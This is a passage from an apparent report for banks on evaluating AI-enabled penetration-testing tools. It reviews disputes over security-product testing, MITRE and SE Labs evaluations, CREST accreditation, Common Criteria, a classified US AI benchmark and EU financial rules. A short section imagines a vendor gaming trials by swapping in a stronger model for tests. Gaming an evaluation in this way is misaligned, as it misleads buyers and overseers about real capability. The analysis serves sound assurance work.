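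The Network Associates text prohibited disclosure to "any third party". Similar words in a bank's contract for an AI hacking tool could cover its supervisor, its auditor or a consultant who helps run the test, so such a clause could matter to a bank even though it has less interest than a magazine in publishing a review. The bank should look for the clause before it signs, while it can still negotiate a right to test.

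Network Associates had one good argument, which it put into new wording in 2001. Software changes often, so testers should check with the company that they have the current version. The same applies to AI tools, and a buyer can ask the vendor to confirm the version and settings without revealing what the test will contain.

### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

NSS Labs, a testing company in Austin, Texas, ran both private and public tests. Vendors commissioned private tests of their own products, and NSS kept the results confidential. In its public tests, NSS compared competing products and sold the report. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS to privately test Falcon, its endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks attacks on computers such as laptops.

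CrowdStrike was unhappy with NSS Labs' private tests of Falcon. It complained, among other things, that legitimate applications such as Adobe and Skype had shown up as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). The two companies were discussing a third round in January 2017 when NSS told CrowdStrike that it also planned to test Falcon publicly.

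CrowdStrike refused to take part in a test by NSS Labs and prohibited NSS from using its software, Falcon. NSS obtained Falcon anyway through a reseller, Constellation. CrowdStrike's terms barred customers from giving outsiders access to Falcon or performing "any competitive analysis" on it. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*, CrowdStrike suspended the account as soon as it learned of the test. On 10 February 2017, it sued to stop NSS from presenting the results four days later at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event.

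In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report. The judge found no sign that NSS had used confidential information from the private test in the public one. If Constellation had broken its contract by sharing the software, an order against NSS could not undo that. The report revealed no trade secrets either, because NSS had tested Falcon as a black box and described only how well it worked. The judge added that CrowdStrike could publicly dispute a wrong result, and that NSS's business would be in danger if any vendor could suppress a report by disputing its methods.

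NSS published its test results on 14 February. Falcon scored 74.17%, while three newer competitors, Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea, scored above 99%. Falcon was one of only two products to get a "Caution" rating, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*. NSS acknowledged at the time that Falcon's rating might have been different if the test had been completed.

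In May 2019 CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled their lawsuits on confidential terms, and NSS retracted the result. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes NSS's statement that the test was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with "prevention capabilities enabled". NSS also apologised for publishing inaccurate results.

The statement is imperfect evidence because NSS may have accepted its wording in the settlement to end the litigation. But it fits the caveat NSS had published in 2017, and it identifies a specific mistake. The earlier court decision doesn't contradict it. The judge described the test data as "likely true and legitimately obtained", but ruled three days after CrowdStrike sued, without full evidence, and only had to decide whether to stop publication.

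Such a mistake can greatly lower a product's score. Suppose a product stops 99% of attacks with its protection on, but the protection is off for a quarter of the test and every attack in that quarter counts as a miss. The product would score about 74%. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of Falcon's score was due to the settings, so this example doesn't show that Falcon deserved 99%. But because the settings alone could produce a gap that large, the 25-point gap between Falcon and its competitors did not show which product was better.

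AI hacking tools have more settings that can go wrong, including safeguards and spending limits. The vendor should therefore approve the settings in writing before the test, and the tester should check the log for refusals and early stops before calculating a score. A bad setup is easier to spot in an offensive tool than in a defensive one, because the offensive tool's log shows what it tried. If a defensive product raises no alert, it may have missed the attack, or someone may have switched it off.

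In other ways the bank is in a weaker position than NSS was. Many AI tools run on the vendor's servers and call a model hosted by another company, so either company can end a test by closing an account, as CrowdStrike did. The ruling on trade secrets may also help a bank less than it helped NSS. NSS revealed nothing about how Falcon detected threats, but an AI tool's full log can contain the vendor's instructions to the model and much of the vendor's method. A bank will probably need the vendor's agreement to show such a log to outsiders.

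NSS withdrew its Falcon result 27 months after publishing the report. The judge had noted that the public loses interest in results for old products once newer ones are on sale. AI tools change faster than endpoint protection did, and the Cybench benchmark was saturated less than 27 months after its release. A buyer therefore needs a way to challenge and repeat a doubtful test within days.

### What private tests and hidden names leave out

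The private tests would have been a problem for buyers even if NSS had made no mistakes. NSS promised vendors that it would never publish the results of private tests. A vendor could therefore commission several, use them to improve its product, and enter a public test only when it expected to do well. This kind of practice is not wrong, but a buyer who sees a single good result from an outside laboratory should ask how many other tests the vendor has commissioned and what the results were.

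SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that NSS also left the names of vendors with low scores and "Caution" ratings out of its public 2019 endpoint test. NSS's chief executive, Jason Brvenik, described the policy as "promote, not demote". The lawsuits may have influenced it, though Brvenik said only that NSS wanted to concentrate on vendors that were doing well. A buyer who can't find a product in the report therefore can't tell whether it did badly or NSS never tested it.

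### The antitrust suit over AMTSO's standard

The next dispute was about how much vendors should know before a test. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, includes both security vendors and testing companies. In May 2018 it adopted a standard that requires testers to show vendors the test plan in advance but doesn't prescribe a testing method.

NSS was a member of AMTSO but refused to follow the standard. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, claiming that vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not comply. NSS said the plan dated from a February 2017 meeting organised by CrowdStrike's chief technology officer. It also cited an email in which Mark Kennedy of Symantec told members that his company would not deal with testers who did not follow the standard. NSS argued that advance notice of a test let vendors adjust their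 products to its threats and give customers a false impression of the products' security.

AMTSO argued that poorly designed tests also do harm. The standard's foreword says that vendors waste money when they have to satisfy opaque or unfair tests, and that tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors discuss the product and the method beforehand. CrowdStrike accused NSS of running a "pay-to-play" business and obtaining products by fraud. NSS said it charged no fee for taking part in its group tests, but it sold private tests to the kind of companies it graded in public.

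In June 2019, the US Justice Department intervened over AMTSO's claim to an antitrust exemption. American antitrust law treats a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se", and judges others by the "rule of reason", under which a court examines their actual effect on competition. A 2004 law exempts standards bodies from the per se rule if their procedures meet certain conditions, including a balance of interests. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the department pointed out that AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. It asked the court not to assume that the exemption applied, but took no position on whether there had been a boycott.

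The department also explained why requiring a large majority doesn't guarantee balance. If a body has 80 vendors and 20 testers as members and needs a 70% vote to adopt a rule, the vendors can pass any rule even if every tester objects.

In August 2019, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the suit but gave NSS a month to amend it. Her order in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* (2019) gives several reasons:

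- NSS had alleged nothing to show that ESET joined a conspiracy. ESET had even voted against the standard. NSS's lawyer said ESET wanted a stricter one, but the complaint did not say so.
- AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members, and the complaint did not explain how that made it part of a boycott.
- The per se claims failed because the standard gave a plausible reason for existing, and NSS had not shown that anyone had cut it off from products it needed or that the vendors dominated the market.
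- The rule-of-reason claims failed because NSS had not properly defined the market or shown harm to competition. By its own account, NSS was still testing products without giving notice.

Freeman did not decide whether AMTSO qualified for the exemption, since the claims failed even without it. CrowdStrike was no longer a defendant by then, because its settlement with NSS had covered this suit too.

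NSS didn't amend its complaint. In December 2019 it announced that it had dropped the case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again (NSS Labs, 2019). No court in that case heard evidence on whether vendors had organised a boycott or whether advance notice spoils a test. Brvenik said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced. An AMTSO board member replied that the suit had been "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

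AMTSO's scheme is still in use. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists a test published in May 2026 that covered products from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Kaspersky and others.

The Falcon test is good evidence for AMTSO's side of the argument. A conversation about settings might have prevented the mistake that NSS later admitted, although CrowdStrike's refusal to take part made that conversation difficult. NSS's objection is also sound, because vendors who know what a test contains can prepare for it. Testers can address both concerns by telling vendors the conditions of a test but not its contents. For a test of the web shop, a bank could disclose the time limit, scoring rules, login details and forbidden actions, while withholding the fact that order numbers expose other customers' addresses.

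Even general information about a test can help an AI tool more than it would help an antivirus program. If the bank announces that half of its planted flaws involve access to other users' records, the vendor can raise the tool's score the same day by adding one sentence to its instructions. The bank should describe the type of system but not the types of flaw.

A bank also has leverage that NSS lacked, because a vendor that refuses the bank's test loses the sale. Vendors lost little by refusing NSS, which wanted to test products whether or not their makers agreed. The bank's leverage would weaken if all the vendors in a market agreed to accept only tests that followed their own standard. A bank therefore benefits from knowing who votes on any standard a vendor cites, including the standards behind the newer accreditation schemes for AI-enabled testing.

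### The versions Qihoo 360 submitted

On 30 April 2015, the antivirus laboratories AV-Comparatives (Austria), AV-Test (Germany) and Virus Bulletin (UK) accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of cheating. An antivirus program uses one or more "engines" to decide whether a file is malicious. Qihoo's product had four, including Qihoo's own QVM and one from the Romanian company Bitdefender.

Every version that Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the laboratories' joint statement that, as far as they could determine, users in Qihoo's main markets received versions with the opposite settings. The laboratories' data indicated that the users' settings gave considerably less protection and were more likely to cause false alarms. The laboratories withdrew all the certifications and rankings that Qihoo's products had earned that year.

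Computerworld Australia's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* explains that the laboratories had received the software directly from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. They got confirmation of the different settings only after several requests. Downloading the product themselves might not have helped, because some of the versions with the Bitdefender engine enabled were in sections of Qihoo's websites that appeared to be public.

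Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports Qihoo's defence that all Chinese antivirus companies adjusted their products for Western laboratories because people in the West behave differently online. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo stopped taking part in the laboratories' tests and denied sending them a different version from the one its customers had. The defence and the denial are compatible if Qihoo meant that the program was the same and only its settings differed. But a user who never changes the settings is protected by the default engine, so the test results did not apply to most of Qihoo's customers.

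The claim about other Chinese companies was convenient for Qihoo, but it had some basis. Soon after, Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* described a similar problem with Tencent, another large Chinese vendor.

The vendor of an AI hacking tool could pass a trial in the same way, by running a strong model behind the trial account and a cheaper one behind the customer's. This would be harder to detect than Qihoo's settings. The antivirus laboratories had copies of the program and could see which engines were active, while a customer of a hosted tool sees only a web page and a list of findings. Asking the tool which model it uses doesn't help, because the vendor controls the answer. The bank can repeat part of the test after delivery, on new targets and with the account its own staff will use.

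Special settings can be legitimate. A bank may want the vendor to adapt the tool to its payment software, and the bank should then test the adapted tool. Cobalt tuned its agents to XBOW's challenges, but it said so. Qihoo was at fault because it let buyers rely on certificates that did not apply to the settings they received.

### How MITRE tests defensive products

MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. Since 2019 it has run the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which vendors volunteer their defensive products for a simulated attack. The best-known version, Enterprise, takes place every year and covers products that protect company networks.

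Trifiletti describes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* how MITRE prepares a round of tests. Its analysts choose real hacking groups, such as APT29 or FIN7, and study their tools and habits. Other staff build the network of an imaginary company, write their own versions of the attackers' tools, and break in step by step as the group would. Each step should leave traces that a good product can detect. Another team works out beforehand what a product should detect at each step and how to limit false alarms. MITRE then publishes what each product detected but does not rank the vendors.

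The 2024 round also measured how products reacted to harmless activity. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. If these rates are the shares of harmless and malicious actions that the products flagged, those products would score below zero on OWASP's scale, which is worse than guessing.

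Techzine reports that critics call MITRE's ATT&CK evaluations an open-book test. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques is public, and before each round vendors receive a document listing the scope and the techniques MITRE may use. MITRE's staff also work with the vendors during the exercise. In Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*, Lex Crumpton of MITRE responds that vendors don't know which of the listed techniques MITRE will choose. She describes the evaluations as a joint effort to improve products and says grades are not the main point.

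The criticism is fair if a buyer treats the result as a grade, because a vendor can prepare for the listed techniques and do well with a product that may still miss a new one. But real attackers routinely reuse known techniques, so a defensive product that covers the whole list is still useful. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a hacking tool. If the vendor knows in advance where the flaws are, the tool no longer has to find them, and the test measures very little. A bank that borrows MITRE's format should therefore keep the realistic network and the step-by-step records, but drop the advance document.

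### From unranked results to 100%

In December 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced "100% detection and 100% protection" with no false positives in that year's round of MITRE's Enterprise evaluations. Palo Alto Networks said its product had detected every technique in the two previous rounds. Field Effect (2026), a smaller vendor, claimed useful detections for every attack step in an earlier MITRE evaluation.

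These three percentages may have different denominators. Suppose an attack has 10 steps, each made up of 8 smaller actions. A product raises an alert for 60 of the 80 actions, including at least one in every step. For 12 of the 60, it does so only after the vendor has changed a setting and repeated the attack. The vendor can claim that the product detected 100% of the steps. It detected 75% of the actions, and 60% before the vendor changed a setting. All three figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only the first would overestimate the product.

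Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told buyers after the 2024 round not to trust claims of 100%. SecurityWeek quotes her as saying that vendors who make these claims probably show only the results that suit them, use unrealistic settings, or treat the exercise as a competition instead of a chance to improve. Some claims of 100% may still be accurate for the measure the vendor chose, and buyers can check them against the results MITRE publishes.

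Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, because there is a lot of data and MITRE doesn't say which outcomes are better. MITRE doesn't rank products because companies have different needs. That is true, but without a ranking, the first summary most buyers see comes from the vendors' marketing departments. A bank can avoid relying on those summaries by deciding before the test which measure will count. For a hacking tool, that might be the number of planted flaws it exploits in one attempt, with no changes to its settings.

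### Vendors who stopped taking part

The number of vendors in the Enterprise round fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) gives 30 for 2023 but shows the same decline since then.

The number of participants fell by eight, but 11 of the 19 vendors on MITRE's 2024 list were missing from its 2025 list, including Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. Three others joined, including CrowdStrike. A buyer therefore can't use either round to compare CrowdStrike with Microsoft.

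Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all said they left MITRE's evaluations because the tests took a lot of resources, which they preferred to use elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks wrote that it had decided to "adjust the focus of our engineering and testing resources". MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, offered a different explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* and related interviews. He said that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right".

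The explanations may both be true, since a harder test takes more preparation. Palo Alto Networks may also have had little to gain from another good result, because it already had two perfect ones to advertise, and competitors could have quoted a lower score. None of the three companies gave this as a reason, but any vendor with a good old score has an incentive to skip a harder test. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor when it got its latest result and whether it has since declined to take the same test.

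MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It set up an advisory council in February 2026 and promised to talk more with vendors and practitioners when designing the 2026 round. MITRE did not appear to have published the results of the 2026 Enterprise round by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the decline has stopped. The 2025 results had come out by 10 December. Field Effect announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 evaluations, but it was not on either Enterprise list, so it may have meant a different MITRE test.

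Some vendors have meanwhile joined PIVOT, a competing programme that the British testing company SE Labs announced in September 2026. The participants are Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs staff imitate known attack groups from the first break-in to the theft or destruction of data. Poireault reports that testing was due to end in October and that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before then.

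Palo Alto Networks joined PIVOT a year after leaving MITRE's test, which shows that it had not given up on outside testing. PIVOT may simply require less work, or it may suit vendors better, and buyers can't tell which until they see how it reports failures. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* promises a comparison of the products, which MITRE does not provide.

PIVOT also records how far an attacker gets, so a product that detects an intruder but lets the attack continue gets a different result from one that stops it early. Recording partial progress is just as useful in a test of hacking tools. A defensive product's result depends on which attackers SE Labs imitates, but a hacking tool chooses its own route, so its tester can't list every step in advance. The tester should give full credit to a tool that reaches the goal by an unexpected route, provided it stayed within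 the agreed scope.

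## Accreditation and government testing of AI hacking tools

A certificate from a recognised body costs a bank less than running its own test and is easier to show to an auditor. Its value depends on what the body checked. Some schemes check that a provider follows a process, some check that a product matches its maker's written claims, and others measure how well a product performs.

Suppose three vendors offer to test the web shop. Vendor A has a certificate confirming that a qualified person reviews every finding before the owner sees it. Vendor B's certificate confirms that version 4.1 of its tool records every command, as documented. Vendor C has a laboratory report showing that its tool exploited 14 of 20 planted flaws in one attempt. Only vendor C has evidence about detection, but its report doesn't cover what happens to the shop's customer data.

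### CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled testing

CREST, the industry body whose surveys of testers appeared earlier, began accepting applications for an AI accreditation on 28 July 2026. The accreditation is based on two new parts of CREST's standards (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7 covers how a company governs its use of AI and what it tells clients, and Annex B adds requirements for using AI in penetration tests. Ten companies, including Packetlabs, ImmuniWeb and Thoropass, had the accreditation by 3 September, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026).

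Applicants submit written evidence and register the employees who deliver the service, according to CREST's *The Accreditation Pathway*. CREST's *Membership FAQs* describes the examples on the application form as suggestions, encourages companies to send whatever best demonstrates their approach, and lets them remove clients' details. CREST's accreditation team reviews the application within six weeks, and a company that fails can resubmit once. In older guidance, CREST also reserves the right to audit a company on site. A company could still choose its best-run job as evidence, so the reviewers might never see a typical one.

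The staff who review applications don't share them with CREST's councils, according to another older CREST page. This is a useful protection because council members may be an applicant's competitors. Member companies vote in council elections and can stand for seats.

CREST's principles for AI-enabled work require competent people to oversee it, "including autonomous or semi-autonomous activities". These people must review the AI's output, challenge its decisions and intervene "where needed". An autonomous agent can therefore qualify, and the principles don't specify how often a person must check what it is doing. A tester who approves each exploit before it runs and one who reads the log the next morning could both claim to have oversight, but only the first could stop a harmful exploit on a live payment system. Annex B may be stricter. Buyers can check the wording, since CREST's *Our Accreditation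 Standards* says that anyone who fills in a short form can get the standards by email.

CREST's public descriptions of the accreditation don't mention an exploit-finding rate, a false-positive rate or a test on planted flaws. CREST's AI page says the accreditation is meant to provide assurance that providers use AI "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, by Kucinic, lists similar topics from the point of view of Packetlabs, one of the ten accredited companies. By contrast, an older CREST page says applicants for its vulnerability assessment accreditation had to pass a technical assessment of their ability and use of tools, while for penetration testing CREST reviewed methods and processes.

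CREST accreditation applies to a company, so it is weak evidence about any particular tool. Packetlabs, which says 95% of its penetration testing is manual, has the same accreditation as ImmuniWeb, which sells an AI-based testing platform. A vendor that only licenses software may not be eligible, because CREST accredits service providers and directs other technology companies to a separate supporters' programme. A bank shouldn't count the missing accreditation against such a vendor's tool.

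Similar labels can also cause confusion. CREST gives companies at its "Pathway+" stage a logo based on a self-assessment that it doesn't independently review. Its "Security Testing of AI" accreditation covers tests of a client's own AI systems. That accreditation launched in August 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*. CREST's AI page still lists specific requirements for using AI in threat-led penetration tests as coming soon.

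### What a certified process can and can't ensure

There is a good case for certifying a process, because a detection test misses some serious risks. A tool could exploit 19 of 20 planted flaws and also send the bank's source code to a company that trains models on it. CREST's principles require providers to tell clients whether their data may be used for training and whether it may leave agreed countries, and to keep traceable records of how they used AI. Compare the Cloud argues that buyers can cite the resulting audit trail in procurement. The trail could also address a leading concern in Intruder's survey, the lack of visibility into what a tool tested.

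A process requirement, such as having a person check every finding, can also still apply after a vendor changes the model, whereas a score from March may not apply to a product that runs on a different model in September. Certification is also cheap. CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* lists a fee of £500 for the AI supplement, while AISI and its partner spent five months building the Zero Energy range.

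CREST can discipline companies that break the rules. In *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, Poireault (2026) quotes CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that the accreditation, unlike voluntary agreements, is part of CREST's complaints and discipline processes. A bank could complain if a provider concealed its use of AI. Complaints are less useful when a provider misses a flaw, because the bank may not learn of it for years and the provider may have followed every rule.

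The main weakness of process certification is that human review removes false findings but doesn't add the flaws a tool missed. Suppose two accredited providers test copies of an online shop with 20 flaws. The first provider's tool reports 30 findings, of which 18 are real, and the second's reports 10, of which 6 are real. Careful reviewers remove every false finding from both lists. Both final reports then have a false discovery rate of zero, but the first misses 2 flaws and the second misses 14.

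Reviewers could also search for flaws themselves, as Packetlabs' testers presumably do. How many they found would depend on their skill, and skill varied widely among the ten professionals who tested the university network.

Accredited providers might still be better at detection, since careless companies are less likely to apply or pass. Finding out would require giving accredited and unaccredited providers the same hidden targets and comparing the results. Without such a study, a bank can reasonably use accreditation to draw up a shortlist, but it has no basis for treating an accredited provider's clean report as more reliable than anyone else's.

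### Common Criteria and claims written by the vendor

Common Criteria is an international standard from the 1990s for certifying the security of IT products. The vendor writes a "security target", which specifies the product version, its security functions, and which threats it should withstand under which conditions. An approved laboratory, which the vendor pays, checks the product against this document and tries to attack it. A national body then issues the certificate. The "evaluation assurance level", from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product.

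Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. The requirements it met were meant for well-managed organisations with non-hostile users, and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that this was little comfort to anyone who connected a computer to the internet. The certificate could be accurate and still not apply to how most customers used the product.

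Vendors sometimes set their own requirements, but governments and industry groups also write "protection profiles", which list what a type of product, such as a firewall, must do. These profiles make it harder for a vendor to leave out an awkward requirement, and they let buyers compare products that met the same profile.

A security target for an AI hacking tool might require it to stay within the agreed scope, encrypt stored findings and record every command. A bank would benefit from having a laboratory confirm that the tool does all this. But these requirements concern the tool's own security, so a tool could meet them and never find a flaw.

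Each Common Criteria certificate names an exact version and configuration, which makes it stricter than CREST's scheme in that respect. If Qihoo's antivirus certificates had done this, customers could have seen that their own settings differed. But evaluations often take many months, and an AI tool may have changed by the time its certificate arrives. A vendor can also switch a hosted tool to another model without changing the version number.

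### The classified US benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

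The designation is meant to give the government early access to powerful models. Under a voluntary framework, developers can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The designation therefore needs only a yes-or-no answer for each model. Two models above the threshold would get the same label even if one exploited twice as many flaws as the other. The label also wouldn't show how many of a model's findings were false.

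A vendor might one day advertise that its tool runs on a covered frontier model. This would be some evidence about the model, but much weaker evidence about the tool. Small banks may encounter such claims directly, because the order also directs agencies to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order doesn't define a covered frontier model. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculates that the definition was due by 1 August, and suggests Congress consider how many such details the order leaves open. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, note that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much the government will make public. Officials are to share assessments with developers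 and researchers only "as appropriate". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Buyers therefore knew who would decide, but not which tasks the models were tested on or what score they needed.

There is an extra reason for secrecy here, because publishing a model's strengths could help criminals. But Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, objects that the process is entirely internal to the government, with no apparent role for independent evaluators. A mistake like Zero Energy's router error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without any outsider noticing.

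Developers can decline to participate, because this part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such a suspension is a risk for a bank, because a tool built on the suspended model may stop working or fall back on a weaker one.

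### What the public institutes publish

The UK's AISI publishes much more about its tests, including models' failures. Its reports on cyber ranges name the models and give the number of runs and successes, often with costs and known faults in the test. This allowed Kovacs and other journalists to report the Zero Energy results by model.

CAISI, its American counterpart, publishes results as well as the advice on cheating described earlier. In September 2025 it released a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on tasks that included cybersecurity. But it has no general duty to publish what it learns from developers. The Congressional Research Service says NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

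The two institutes mostly test models, so their results can help a bank check one part of a vendor's claim. If the vendor names the model behind its tool, the bank can look up how that model performed and under what conditions. If the model performed poorly, the bank would have reason to ask what the vendor's harness adds.

### The UK's plan for an assurance market

The UK government has also tried to encourage private companies to check AI systems. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. "Assurance" here means measuring and communicating how far people can trust an AI system. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in this market and estimates that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects that this will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed.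 Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market, so most of the £1 billion probably did not come from the kind of outside check a bank would want.

The roadmap sets out plans for supporting these firms, including an £11 million innovation fund and work towards a professional certification scheme. It doesn't certify any company or tool, so a vendor that cites it hasn't shown official approval. The government's website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", though this label alone doesn't mean that the next government has dropped the policy.

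### Who pays, and who controls the result

These schemes differ in who could influence a result or keep it from buyers.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses what to examine | What becomes public | What leads to a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | The provider | The provider selects evidence to meet CREST's standard | The names of accredited companies | Annual renewal, with periodic reassessment |
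| Common Criteria | The vendor | The vendor, sometimes within a published profile | The certificate and a summary report | A significant change or an expired certificate |
| Classified US benchmark | The US government | The US government | Very little so far | A new model whose developer takes part |
| AISI's ranges | The UK government | AISI | Results that AISI decides to publish | AISI's decision to test another model |

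CREST's income depends partly on accepting applicants. A new company with revenue under £1 million pays £2,000 before tax to apply for the penetration testing accreditation and the AI supplement. If CREST accepts the company, it earns at least £9,000 more before tax in the first year, from a £1,500 joining fee and a membership fee of at least £7,500. The incentive is weaker for existing members, who pay the same £500 for the supplement whether they pass or fail, although CREST would still want to keep them as members. But CREST's accreditation would lose its value if companies with poor practices regularly passed.

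The companies under assessment also help to write the rules, as they do at AMTSO. CREST developed the new requirements with its AI Working Group, which is open to industry experts. Poireault (2026) reports in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* that CREST calls its model "self-regulation" and hopes its AI charter will make regulation less necessary. Practitioners' involvement probably makes the requirements more realistic, because they know where AI tools go wrong, but few of them would welcome having to publish how many flaws they miss.

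Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they assess. But like Irregular, they usually need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, which gives the developer some influence even if it has no formal right to change a report.

AI developers have recently made formal agreements about some outside evaluators' rights to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI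 can redact confidential information and request delays.

METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because METR works by agreement with the company it examines and lacks a bank examiner's legal powers.

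A developer's right to redact is harmless if it is used only to hide the details of an unpatched flaw, which protects the public and doesn't affect the score. But the score could be impossible to interpret if the developer removes the number of attempts or the safeguards in force. Delays can also make a report less useful, since one that arrives three months late may describe a model that customers no longer use.

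These agreements cover AI developers' models and safety practices, but a bank could ask a tool vendor to accept similar terms for an outside test. The vendor would have no veto, the report would mark every redaction, and any delay would have a fixed limit. In the web shop example, vendor C could remove its private instructions to the model from the laboratory's report, but not the score of 14 out of 20 or the conditions of the test.

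Few of these arrangements would require a new review if a vendor replaced the model behind its tool. A company that received CREST's accreditation in September 2026 could change models several times before its next annual renewal. Common Criteria requires a review of significant changes but relies on the vendor to report them. The bank's contract can fill this gap by requiring notice and a repeat of the detection test whenever the vendor changes the model, harness, safeguards or spending limit.

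## What procurement, financial and advertising law requires

A bank that hires an accredited vendor still has its own legal duties to choose suitable suppliers, test its systems and fix the flaws the tests reveal. The vendor's main duty under advertising law is to have evidence for its claims. Few of these rules require anyone to measure how many flaws a tool finds.

### Yearly tests under EU financial law

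The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. The text on EUR-Lex requires all but the smallest of these firms to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent, but they can be the firm's own staff if the firm avoids conflicts of interest.

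Article 25 gives examples of suitable tests, including penetration tests, source code reviews and scanning software, so an AI tool can do much of this testing. The firm must also have procedures to classify and remedy every issue the tests reveal. A tool that reports many false findings therefore adds to the firm's compliance work.

A bank that buys a hosted AI tool must carry out due diligence on the vendor, make sure it is suitable, and remain fully responsible for complying with DORA. If the tool supports a critical function, the contract must contain "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". This is the closest DORA comes to requiring a detection rate, but it doesn't specify what to measure, and a target such as 99.9% uptime can be precise without measuring how well the tool finds flaws.

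Supervisors have recently gone a little further. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) is a letter to the heads of the large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises. It suggests that banks thoroughly assess the benefits and risks of AI-based scanning tools before deploying them, and keep them under human oversight. Banks had to submit action plans by 31 October, but the letter offers these measures only for consideration and doesn't explain how to assess a tool.

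The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs) warn in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) that yearly penetration tests may be insufficient against AI-driven attacks. They suggest testing more often, which favours automated tools because they cost less to rerun. But running a tool more often won't reveal a type of flaw it can't recognise.

### Threat-led tests and who may carry them out

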